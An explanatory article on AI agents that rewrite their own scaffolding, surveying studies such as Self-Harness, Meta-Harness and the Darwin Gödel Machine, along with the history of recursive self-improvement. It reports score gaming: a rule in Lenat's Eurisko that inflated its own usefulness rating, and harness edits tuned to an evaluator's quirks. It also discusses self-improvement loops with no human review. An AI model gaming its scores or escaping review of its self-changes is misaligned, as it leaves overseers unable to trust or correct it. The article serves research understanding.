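# Can AI systems build their own scaffolding, and can the process run out of control?

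## What is a harness, and what counts as an AI system building its own?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run programs, browse the web, and keep working over many steps until a job is done. Engineers call that software the harness, or the scaffolding. At first people wrote all of it, but language models can now write and revise harnesses too, including the ones they run inside, and researchers have begun to measure what happens when they do. As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the underlying idea of a machine that improves whatever makes it perform well, and he expected such a machine to far surpass human intelligence.

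### One coding task

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a function that rejects 29 February as a date. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the programmer's request into a single text and sends it to the model. The model returns more text, perhaps including a request to run the project's tests. The model can't run anything itself, so the harness picks out the request, runs the tests in a sealed-off copy of the project, adds the error message to the text and calls the model again. The model might next request the contents of a file, then return a corrected line, which the harness writes into the file. Eventually the model reports that the bug is gone. A simple harness stops there, but a more thorough one first reruns the tests and, if 29 February still fails, returns the failure to the model and continues.

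The model did not change during any of this. A model is a trained neural network, and its weights, the numbers set in training, determine how it turns input text into output text. Using the model does not change its weights. While the weights stay the same, the model is "frozen", and any change in what the agent can do has to come from the harness.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, write an agent as a pair:

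agent = (model, harness), or (m, h).

Under this definition, a harness consists of three procedures. One builds the text the model receives at each step, another carries out the model's chosen action and records the result, and the third determines when to stop. The model's only role in the loop is to turn the current text into the next action.

De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, cuts the same object into four parts and asks what goes missing without each. All four are text or code, so a model that can write text and code can edit them:

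- Context and memory: what the model sees at each step, and what notes survive from earlier ones. Without some selection, old output piles up and useful information drowns in it. A possible edit is a saved note giving the command that runs this project's tests.
- Control of the loop: how often to call the model, with what instructions, and what to do after an error. Without a loop the system answers once and stops. An edit might add a planning step before any file changes.
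- Tools: the actions on offer. Without them the model can neither inspect the project nor alter it. An edit might replace a tool that prints entire files with one that finds the relevant lines.
- Checks before stopping: tests, limits and other controls that do not depend on the model's obedience. Without them an agent can report a success that never happened. The rerun of the date tests is one such check.

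"Harness" is also commonly used in the term "evaluation harness", which runs an agent through a set of tasks and grades it. De Macedo separates the two by timing, since an agent's harness acts during the work and an evaluation harness grades the work afterwards. "Evaluator" is a plainer name for whatever does the grading.

### How much difference does the harness make?

A system that rewrote its own harness would matter little if harnesses barely affected results. *How good is your harness?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tried to measure their effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This benchmark, introduced in *Terminal-Bench* (2026), has 89 hard tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each leaderboard score is for a model paired with a harness, so the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The ICML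 study used a statistical method to attribute the variation in agents' scores to their models and their harnesses. Picking the best harness brought gains comparable to picking the best model. Some harnesses also worked better with some models than with others.

Such a split is easiest to understand when every model runs in every harness. Wang and colleagues treat each run's score as the sum of the overall average, the model's usual advantage, the harness's usual advantage, an "interaction" term for how well this model suits this harness, and noise between repeat runs. They ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variance, which is substantial but less than the model's share.

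A much larger experiment suggests that the harness matters even less. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model once in a general-purpose harness called Terminus-2 and once in its own vendor's product. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness.

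These results conflict less than they seem to. The eight models ranged from leading systems down to the very small GPT-5-nano, while the four harnesses were all established ones. Testing a wide range of models with a narrow range of harnesses will make the model look decisive. Near the top of a leaderboard, the situation is reversed. The LessWrong forum post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* analyzed public Terminal-Bench 2.0 data and found that ranks 5 to 13 fell within five percentage points of each other, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone varied by 15 points across four harnesses. Gemini 3 Pro varied by only 4. The ICML finding of rough parity is therefore best read as a result about the options on one benchmark, and it doesn't establish the relative importance of models and harnesses in general.

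Part of the effect may also come from speed. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and repaired them in version 2.1, which barely changed the ranking of agents. On the repaired version, moving an OpenAI model from the company's own Codex harness to Terminus-2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, because Terminus-2 was slower and had been running out of time on problems that the model could solve.

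The interaction term is the most interesting one for a system that builds its own harness. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tests reasoning over very long inputs. On a task of finding the odd memo out, the model GPT-5.6-sol scored 44% with no harness, 100% in a harness called mini-swe-agent and 10% in another called OpenCode. But mini-swe-agent made the same model worse at a different kind of task. A vendor's own harness is not always the best match for its model either. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 configurations, and OpenAI's harness, Codex, never gave OpenAI's GPT model its highest score. If the right harness depends on both the model and the task, engineers have to refit harnesses with every release, which is an obvious reason to automate the process.

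### Five things a system can change

"Self-improvement" covers everything from fixing a typo to retraining a neural network, so we need names for two roles. The task agent is the model and harness that do the work, such as repairing the date function. The improver is the model or program that proposes changes. They can be separate systems or the same one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "improver" more broadly, for the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates the improver from the evaluator, which may or may not be open to change.

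A system might then change any of the following.

1. Its answer. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model drafts a reply, criticises the draft and rewrites it. The agent begins its next task exactly as it began this one.
2. A tool written during one task. An agent with 4,000 log files to search might write a short script that extracts the relevant lines, and use it for the rest of the job. If the harness then wipes the workspace, the script goes too.
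3. The harness it keeps for later tasks. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model works from records of failed runs and proposes small edits to the harness around it, and the edits that pass a set of tests stay in place.
4. The improver. Here the system rewrites the instructions or code that produce the revisions. The Gödel Agent, a program that rewrites its own code, belongs at this level so far as that code includes the part that writes the next revision. Its name recalls Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving the change worthwhile.
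5. The model's weights. In STaR, a model generates worked reasoning, a filter discards the bad examples, and further training on the remainder alters the network itself.

Persistence separates the first two levels from the others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, notes that refined answers vanish at the end of an episode, while harness changes can accumulate indefinitely. By that standard, an agent is building its own harness when it saves a script to a tool library that it loads in later sessions, but not when it uses the same script once and discards it.

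It also matters who approves the change. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic signal does the checking while people audit the outcomes, and closed loops with no human review. An engineer who asks a model to write a new search tool, reads the code and installs it is using AI to build a harness, but it would be a stretch to say the system is building its own. Plenty of harness code is probably written this way. The clearer cases are those where the model works out what to change from its own record of failures and an automatic test determines which changes are kept. Most of the work in the survey falls into the second category, where people still audit the results.

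### Good's explosion and Yudkowsky's seed

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. His argument, which Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes in full, is that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

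The date was wrong, but Good's argument does not depend on it. The argument depends on starting with a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, including machine design. It therefore has little bearing on a weaker system that can edit only some of its own parts, such as a frozen model revising its harness. It also leaves out how much harder each successive design becomes, a factor that later models of growth include.

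Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, started from the weaker system. In the mailing-list post *Re: seed AI* (1999), he said he had invented the term "seed AI" and explained it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defines it more fully as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

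The 2002 paper divides any improving process into an improver and a "content base", the stock of things being improved. In a weakly self-improving process, the content base grows while the improver stays roughly constant. Yudkowsky's example is human culture, where knowledge accumulates faster and faster because each piece makes the next easier to acquire, but human brains have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the content base also make the improver more intelligent, as would happen in a seed AI.

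Yudkowsky was more cautious about the consequences than the term's later reputation might suggest. He wrote that a first improvement may make a second possible without making a third possible, and that human programmers would do nearly all the useful work early on. Since nobody had seen a strongly self-improving process, he argued that it could be slower than culture's exponential growth at first and faster later. He also warned that recursive self-improvement is a consequence of having a seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

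### Repeated improvement is not yet recursive

Liu and colleagues have a notation that makes the difference between the weak and strong cases easy to see. Slightly simplified, it is

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ).

X is the thing being improved, such as a harness, Φ is the feedback on how it performed, I is the improver in the broad sense, and k counts the rounds. If X gets better over many rounds while I stays the same, the process is repeated improvement. Recursive self-improvement requires I to get better too, so that the system becomes better at producing its next improvement.

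Repeated improvement and recursive improvement can produce the same task scores, so scores alone can't be used to tell them apart. A harness might solve 40 of 100 test problems, then 52 after one revision and 58 after another. Those gains could come from an improver that is getting better at revising harnesses, or from a fixed improver working through a list of obvious faults. *Self-Harness* appears to be a case of repeated improvement, because the harness changes but the routine of collecting failures, proposing edits and testing them stays the same from round to round. To show recursion, an experimenter would have to give the old and new improvers the same starting harness, feedback and computing budget, and find that the new one's revisions produce larger gains.

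That test is still needed when one system plays both roles. A better coding agent may also be better at rewriting coding agents, since both jobs involve writing code. But repairing a date function and working out why a harness fails across hundreds of tasks are different skills, and Liu and colleagues stress that gains in the first need not bring gains in the second.

Chen and colleagues instead distinguish systems mainly by their evaluator. They call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator "bounded self-refinement", and reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also modify the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard left. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey are in the bounded category. A system can be recursive in the sense of Liu and colleagues and still have a fixed evaluator. For example, it might rewrite its improver,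 and get better at rewriting it, while being scored by a set of tests that it can't change.

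## How does a model rewrite its own harness?

Most systems that revise a harness go round the same cycle. They run some tasks, look for failures that keep coming back, change the harness and test whether the change helped. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, compared more than a dozen of these systems and divided the cycle into four stages:

1. Diagnose. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the system saves a full record of each run: what the model read, which commands it issued, what came back and how the evaluator graded the result. The improver then looks for failures that several runs share.
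2. Propose. The improver writes changes to the harness's code or instructions, each aimed at one of those failures.
3. Validate. The changed harness attempts the tasks again, usually along with others whose records the improver has never seen.
4. Deploy. A change that passes goes into the harness, and the next round starts from the new version. Some systems instead keep an archive of versions, or pick a different version for each kind of task.

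The model stays frozen throughout.

### From a failed run to a loop breaker

One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task is to write a script that extracts data from a compiled program. In the *Self-Harness* experiments, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the script but then failed to overwrite or edit the file. It kept trying, eventually deleted the file, and stopped. The run failed because there was no script to evaluate.

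"No script" describes how the run ended but not why. An agent might also leave no file because it ran out of time or saved its work in the wrong folder, and each problem needs a different fix. *Self-Harness* therefore gives every failure three labels: what the evaluator rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general kind of behaviour it was. For the extractor run, the labels would be something like "required file missing", "caused by the agent" and "repeats a failing action". Two failures go in the same group only if all three labels match. Large groups that a harness edit could plausibly fix go to the top of the list.

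The same Qwen model then proposes improvements to the harness. It receives the groups of failures, the editable parts of the harness, examples of successful behaviour to preserve, and a summary of earlier attempts. It writes several distinct proposals, keeping each as small as possible and noting what each might break. Qwen's proposals included an instruction not to rerun a failed command unchanged, and code that responds to a tool error by directing the agent back to the missing output file.

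Edits like these are loop breakers. A simple one counts how many times in a row the same command has failed. After three failures, the harness inserts a message telling the model to try something else. The model no longer has to detect the loop by itself, though it may not follow the message.

Each proposal becomes a candidate harness, which attempts every task twice. The tasks are split into a held-in set, whose failures the improver studies, and a held-out set, whose records it never sees. *Self-Harness* keeps a candidate only if it does better on at least one set and no worse on the other. It rejects a candidate that gains five passes on the held-in tasks but loses one on the held-out tasks, even though the total has gone up.

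The final harness included four of Qwen's edits. In the extractor task, the agent again hit tool errors, but this time the harness directed it to the missing file. It rebuilt the script, corrected how it read the data, tested the output and left everything in place for the evaluator.

### Why a single failure misleads

Some runs fail through bad luck. The model mistypes a search pattern, or a tool times out once, and the next attempt would have worked. One record isn't enough to distinguish a slip like that from a permanent fault, such as a shell that forgets the current folder between commands. According to Shah and Kathrotia, when an improver responds to each failure with a new rule, the instruction file fills up with rules against things that were never a real problem. Some of the rules contradict each other, and the model has to read them all on every task.

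Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 runs. In one failure it mistyped a pattern, and in 14 it installed a program with one command and couldn't find it with the next. Only the installation problem is worth changing the harness for, and the improver can use those 14 cases to check that its repair works.

Repeated attempts at the same task can also show whether a failure comes from the harness or from a limit of the model. If the model works out the right correction but the editing tool rejects its format, the fault is in the harness. If every tool works and every attempt still fails on the same piece of chemistry, a loop breaker won't help, and Shah and Kathrotia recommend not changing the harness.

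*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the record of earlier runs an improver needs, using text classification tasks such as predicting criminal charges from case descriptions. One improver had only the code and scores of earlier harnesses, and its best harness reached 41.3% accuracy on the tasks used in the search. A second also had written summaries of the runs, and its best harness reached 38.7%. A third had access to the complete run records, and its best harness reached 56.7%. Even the third improver's median harness, at 50.0%, beat the best from either of the others. The summaries may have been so little help because they had to leave out details before anyone knew which ones had caused a failure.

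### The objective

Shah and Kathrotia write the aim of the whole cycle as a constrained optimisation problem. Slightly simplified, it is:

choose h to maximise E[R(τ)]

subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B and G(h, h₀) = 1.

Here h is the harness and τ is the record of one run on a task.

- Expected success, E[R(τ)]. R is 1 if an external evaluator passes the run and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over all the tasks the agent might face, and over the luck of individual runs.
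- Token budget, E[C(τ)] ≤ B. C is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, that a run consumes. Its average must not exceed B. Without this limit, an improver could often raise the success rate just by letting the agent work for longer.
- Gate against regressions, G(h, h₀) = 1. The gate opens only if the new code actually runs and the harness does no worse than the starting harness, h₀, on a separate set of validation tasks.

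The gate is there because nobody can measure expected success directly. An improver is given a few dozen tasks and can raise its score on them by exploiting their quirks. But the formula as written compares each new harness only with the original, so a version could lose half of the earlier gains and still pass. *Self-Harness* is stricter because it compares each candidate with the current version, but its acceptance rule has no token budget.

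Shah and Kathrotia tried their version on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The task agent was Gemini 3.8 Flash in a 142-line seed harness that allowed 12 turns per task. A Gemini 4 model acted as the improver and edited one of the harness's four files at a time. One proposal raised the limit to 18 turns. The agent then solved more development tasks but fewer validation tasks, and it exceeded the budget of 110,000 tokens, so the gate rejected the change. The three accepted edits shortened old output, limited how much of a file the agent saw at once, and stopped it from finishing with an empty or untested fix.

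The resulting harness solved 16 of 40 held-out tasks, compared with 2 for the seed, and used less than half as many tokens per task. Another improver rewrote all four files at once with no gate or budget, and its harness solved 17. That difference is too small to be meaningful with so few tasks, but the ungated harness used almost ten times as many tokens, so the clear benefit of the constraints was lower token use. The seed's low score also left a lot of room for improvement.

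A third improver could only add written rules. Its first rule forbade the agent from finishing with an empty or untested fix, almost exactly the requirement that the accepted code enforced. The agent kept finishing with such fixes and solved only 1 of the 40 tasks.

### The Self-Harness results

*Self-Harness* started from a deliberately sparse harness made up of a short prompt and basic tools for reading, writing and editing files and running commands. Three open models each improved their own copy. The experiment used 64 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, leaving out those that needed unreliable web resources or input other than text. The latest version of the paper adds 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench checked by developers, and 180 from AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated versions of apps such as Venmo and Spotify.

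| Pass rate (%), seed → final | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, held-in | 43.0 → 50.0 | 15.1 → 36.0 | 47.7 → 57.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, held-out | 40.5 → 61.9 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, all tasks | 46.0 → 52.5 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 52.0 → 55.5 |
| AppWorld, all tasks | 48.6 → 58.9 | 22.5 → 52.2 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

Every score rose, but the held-out gains on Terminal-Bench are weaker evidence than they look. The percentages correspond to 21 tasks with two attempts each, so the improvements amount to nine, six and six extra successes out of 42. The gate also used the held-out tasks to select the final harness, rejecting every candidate that lowered the score on them. An edit with no effect would still pass about a quarter of the time if chance alone made each of the two scores equally likely to rise or fall. A third set of tasks,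 used only at the end, would have given a less biased estimate.

The run records are better evidence that the edits had an effect. With the seed harness, MiniMax M2.5 ran out of time on a counting task because it kept exploring a dataset after finding the information it needed. Its final harness includes an instruction to create the required output file early, and it redirects the model after a long series of tool calls. With this harness, the model found the right data for the same task, computed the total, wrote the answer and read the file back. GLM-5 had a different weakness, and its harness gained an instruction to make newly installed programs available in later shell sessions.

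GLM-5's gain on AppWorld is the largest in the table, and it came from two rules. One requires the agent to read every page of a list before changing any records, which is good practice almost anywhere. The other has it return no answer when a task asks only for an action, which seems to have more to do with what AppWorld's evaluator accepts. On SWE-bench Verified, the two stronger models gained only 6.5 and 3.5 points. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels that benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so I would put little weight on differences of that size.

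### The same loop without a gate

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) removed most of this structure. One frozen model solved 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the complete records and rewrote the harness it was running in. The model started from 49 lines of code and could change almost anything, subject to a limit on the number of new lines. A new version had to run without crashing but didn't have to score better than the old one.

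After five rounds, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each gained about 5 points on held-out tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash had gained about 2, which could be chance. GPT-5.6 Luna had lost 9. In its first round, Luna added code that deleted old messages when the conversation grew too long. The deletions removed information the agent needed, so its runs got longer. Luna attributed the longer runs to useless repetition and cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. By then, in tasks that involved talking to a user, the harness was deleting the user's requests, and the agent kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out.

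A gate would probably have stopped this decline, because each cut would have had to pass a comparison with the previous version, but it would not have corrected Luna's diagnosis. Shah and Kathrotia advise using a stronger, separate improver when the task agent is small or works outside coding. However, Qwen's gains in *Self-Harness* suggest that a fairly small model can edit its own harness if the system groups the failures for it and tests each edit.

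### Handing the job to another agent

Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, as a separate improver. The harness being revised can use a different model, and the improver's own harness stays fixed. Meta-Harness has no grouping stage and no gate. Each candidate harness gets a folder containing its code, scores and complete run records, and the improver searches the folders with ordinary file commands. In one Terminal-Bench search, the improver read a median of 82 files per round. The system keeps every working candidate and selects the best at the end, typically after testing about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

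The search started from a hand-written harness, Terminus-KIRA, which scored 64.4%, and the improver's results were worse than that for six rounds in a row. The first two candidates fixed different apparent bugs and scored 58.9% and 57.8%. Before the third attempt, the improver identified a change that both shared, a new prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself, and wrote that it might be making agents delete files they still needed. The third candidate restored the old prompt, kept the bug fixes and scored 63.3%. This supported the improver's explanation, although the fixes still hadn't raised the score above the original harness's.

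Three more changes to the prompt and control loop failed. The best candidate of the run came in round seven, when the improver left the existing behaviour alone and added about 80 lines of code that run before the agent starts. The code lists the workspace's files, programming languages and installed software in the first prompt, which saves the agent the two to four turns it would usually spend finding them.

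It's hard to see how an improver that saw only scores could have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the bug fixes. But the log covers only one search, and Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so the final score is weak evidence of how the harness would perform on other work. The final harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven tasks. Those tasks needed specialised software that an agent could not assume was present, such as chess engines or bioinformatics libraries, so the benefit at least appeared where we would expect it if the improver's explanation were right.

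### Writing tools in the middle of a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that modifies its own harness within a single task. The agent starts with mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of code that offers only a command line. The opening prompt allows the agent to write its own tools, which are scripts that it saves and runs. After every command, the harness appends a short message prompting the model to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help.

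Some of the tools guard against easy mistakes on the command line. The editing command sed reports success even if the text to be replaced isn't in the file, so an agent can believe it has fixed a bug when nothing has changed. The agent's own editing tool prints a warning when this happens. Other tools are made for a single problem. When working on a library catalogue, the agent wrote a reader for MARC files, a format for bibliographic records, so that it could inspect the test cases. An engineer could have supplied that tool in advance only if they had known the problem would come up.

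The reminder after each step helped more than the opening prompt's permission to make tools. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without tool-making, 64% when only the opening prompt mentioned it, and 76% with the reminder. This subset probably overstates the gain. On all 500 problems, the full system raised the same model's score from 70.6% to 75.4%, and three other models gained between 3 and 4 points. The small model GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14% on the 50 problems, because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

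The agent discards all its tools when the task ends, so no evaluator decides which to keep. Xia and colleagues propose saving useful tools for later tasks, which would require a way to choose among them.

### What the systems keep inventing

Different models and search methods arrive at a fairly short list of mechanisms. Shah and Kathrotia identify five families of them, and Xu's runs add some more basic ones:

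- Checks before finishing. The harness won't let the agent stop until the required files exist or the tests have run. Three of Xu's four models added a completion check in their second round. GPT-5.6 Sol later moved it into a fresh conversation, on the grounds that a model rereading its own work tends to repeat its earlier reasoning.
- Loop breakers. The harness counts repeated errors or identical commands and pushes the agent to change its approach.
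- Recovery from empty turns. A model sometimes spends its whole allowance on reasoning and never issues a command. The harness catches the empty reply, summarises where the model had got to and asks it to continue.
- Memory between steps. The harness restores the working folder and software settings from one command to the next, or keeps notes on the current goal.
- Checks that an action took effect. A harness for desktop software compares screenshots to confirm that a click changed something, and one for robots checks the physical state before moving on.
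- Limits on output, time and history. All four of Xu's models added these within two rounds. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that involves searching a large collection of documents, one broad search could print tens of millions of characters and abort the run. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34% there with the seed and 90% with its evolved harness, mainly because that harness cut long output short.

For olympiad mathematics, Lee and colleagues' improver built a harness that sorts problems into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, then uses a different method for each category to find similar solved examples. The improver also built a text classifier that makes a provisional guess, looks up five past examples that support the guess and five with other labels, and prompts the model to decide again.

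Calling some of these changes inventions may be generous, because time limits and shortened output are ordinary engineering, and the models' training data probably included many versions of them. The seed also influences which changes appear. Xu's prompt mentioned subagents, which are helper agents with their own instructions, but none of the evolved harnesses contained one. The seed in *Self-Harness* had an empty slot for subagents, and MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen both filled it on SWE-bench Verified.

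Much of the improvement comes from preventing crashes and timeouts. Xu sorted unsuccessful runs into crashes, timeouts and wrong answers. With the seed harness, 4% to 7% of each model's runs crashed, and evolution cut this to about 2% or less. Wrong answers did not become rarer, even for the three models whose scores rose, because many of the runs that no longer crashed or timed out then finished with a wrong answer. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. GLM-5.3 was the exception, with more than half of its gain coming from runs that had finished with a wrong answer under the seed harness.

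## What happens when the improving program is rewritten too?

*Self-Harness* and Meta-Harness never revise their own procedure for improving a harness, but the agents in Xu's experiments rewrote the harness they were using to do the rewriting. A program that rewrites its own improver might find better edits with each round. It might also damage the part it needs for repairs, so the oldest design for such a program requires a proof before every change.

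### From proof to testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the Gödel machine in 2003. It works on whatever problem its designers set and, at the same time, searches for mathematical proofs about its own code. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, sum up its rule in a sentence: the machine may make any change to itself that "provably yields higher expected utility than not making it". In symbols:

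replace p with p′ only after proving that E[U | p′] > E[U | p].

Here p is the current program, p′ is the rewritten one, and U is the utility, the score the designers want the machine to maximise. E is an average over everything that might happen. The rule also applies to the code that searches for proofs, so the improver can be rewritten like any other part.

Nobody knows how to prove that a change to a harness will improve it. A proof would need a mathematical account of how a trained network will respond to new instructions or tools, on tasks it hasn't seen yet. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which may confuse a coding agent in some setups even though it seems certain to help. Instead of requiring a proof, their system makes the change, runs the new version on a benchmark, and looks at the score.

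An experiment is much weaker evidence than a proof. An agent that passes 30 of 60 tasks, when its parent passed 27, may just have been lucky. A test also measures only how an agent performs now, while the Gödel machine's rule covers everything that follows from a change. A system that keeps only immediate improvements would discard a rewrite that lowers the score today but might make a much better version possible later.

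### Eurisko, STOP and agents written as code

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko was an early practical attempt, decades before language models. Lenat built it in 1981, according to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language history of self-improving AI. Eurisko solved problems with rules of thumb. It could create, revise and rate those rules, and apply the same machinery to itself. It entered the national championship of *Traveller TCS*, a space-battle game, by designing fleets, simulating battles and adjusting its strategy after defeats. It won in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, won again in 1982. In an early case of score gaming, one of Eurisko's rules of thumb earned a near-perfect usefulness rating by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries.

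Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied a language model to the same problem. Their seed improver is a short program that takes three inputs: some code to improve, a function that scores code, and access to a language model. It requests several better versions from the model and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can take its own source as the thing to improve. That requires a way to score improvers, and STOP uses the average result an improver achieves on ordinary tasks:

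û(I) = the average of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks.

I is the improver, L is the language model, s is a starting solution to a task, and u scores solutions to that task. In round t, the current improver rewrites itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The practice task was learning parity with noise. A hidden subset of the bits in a string determines its label, some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score rose over the first three rounds. One of the improvers GPT-4 wrote kept the three best solutions so far, switched between refining them and trying something new, and tracked which approach produced more improvements. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, self-rewriting made the improver worse.

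Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, on five other problems without changing it further. It beat the seed improver on all of them. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on a problem about assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, used language models to search over whole agents. It represents each agent as code, so the search can in principle reach any combination of prompts, tools and control flow. A "meta-agent" writes a new agent, a benchmark scores it, and the meta-agent uses the results so far to write the next one. The meta-agent itself never changes, so ADAS is a case of repeated improvement.

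### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine removes the separation between the agent that solves tasks and the one that edits code. Each agent in it does both jobs, on the theory that rewriting a coding agent is just another coding task. The model stays frozen. The first agent has a command line and a crude editing tool that can only view or overwrite entire files. Each round then has five steps:

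1. Choose a parent. The system keeps an archive of agents and draws one at random, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. Pick something to change. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then writes a feature request of the kind a programmer might receive.
3. Edit. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
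4. Test. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents go on to a further 140.
5. Store. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards it otherwise.

The chance of choosing an agent as the parent is proportional to

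w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After four working children, its weight is down to 0.1. An agent that solved only 20% of its tasks and has no children gets about 0.05, so the system still returns to weak agents now and then.

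Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best score rose from 20% to 50%. The final agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a particular passage. It also made several attempts at each problem and used another model call to choose among them. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, had scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

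A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The best score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain is more reliable, because when many agents are tested on only 50 tasks, the top score is partly due to luck.

### How much did the changing improver contribute?

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature missing. In the version with a frozen improver, the first agent edits every parent, which reproduces the ADAS approach. In the version with no archive, each working child replaces its parent. The greedy version keeps the archive but always chooses the highest scorer from it.

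| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Frozen improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the improving program frozen, the system still achieved about three-fifths of its full gain on both benchmarks. Removing the archive reduced the gain much more, to three points on SWE-bench and zero on Polyglot. The search method therefore contributed more to the result than self-rewriting did, even though the system is named for self-rewriting.

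The remaining gap between the frozen and changing improvers is harder to interpret because the two versions had equal numbers of rounds but not equal budgets. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and a run with the frozen improver cost about $10,000. More money might have helped the frozen improver, although its gains had levelled off early. The share of agents that could still edit code is a more direct sign that the changing improver got better at its job. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% under the frozen improver. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point gap is unlikely to be the result of one lucky run.

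Tests of whether the improvements carry over to other models gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with two other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the first agent solved 19.0%. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini barely beat the first agent when both ran with other models, scoring 33.3% against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues read both sets of results as evidence that the improvements carry over, but each Polyglot difference is about three tasks out of 225.

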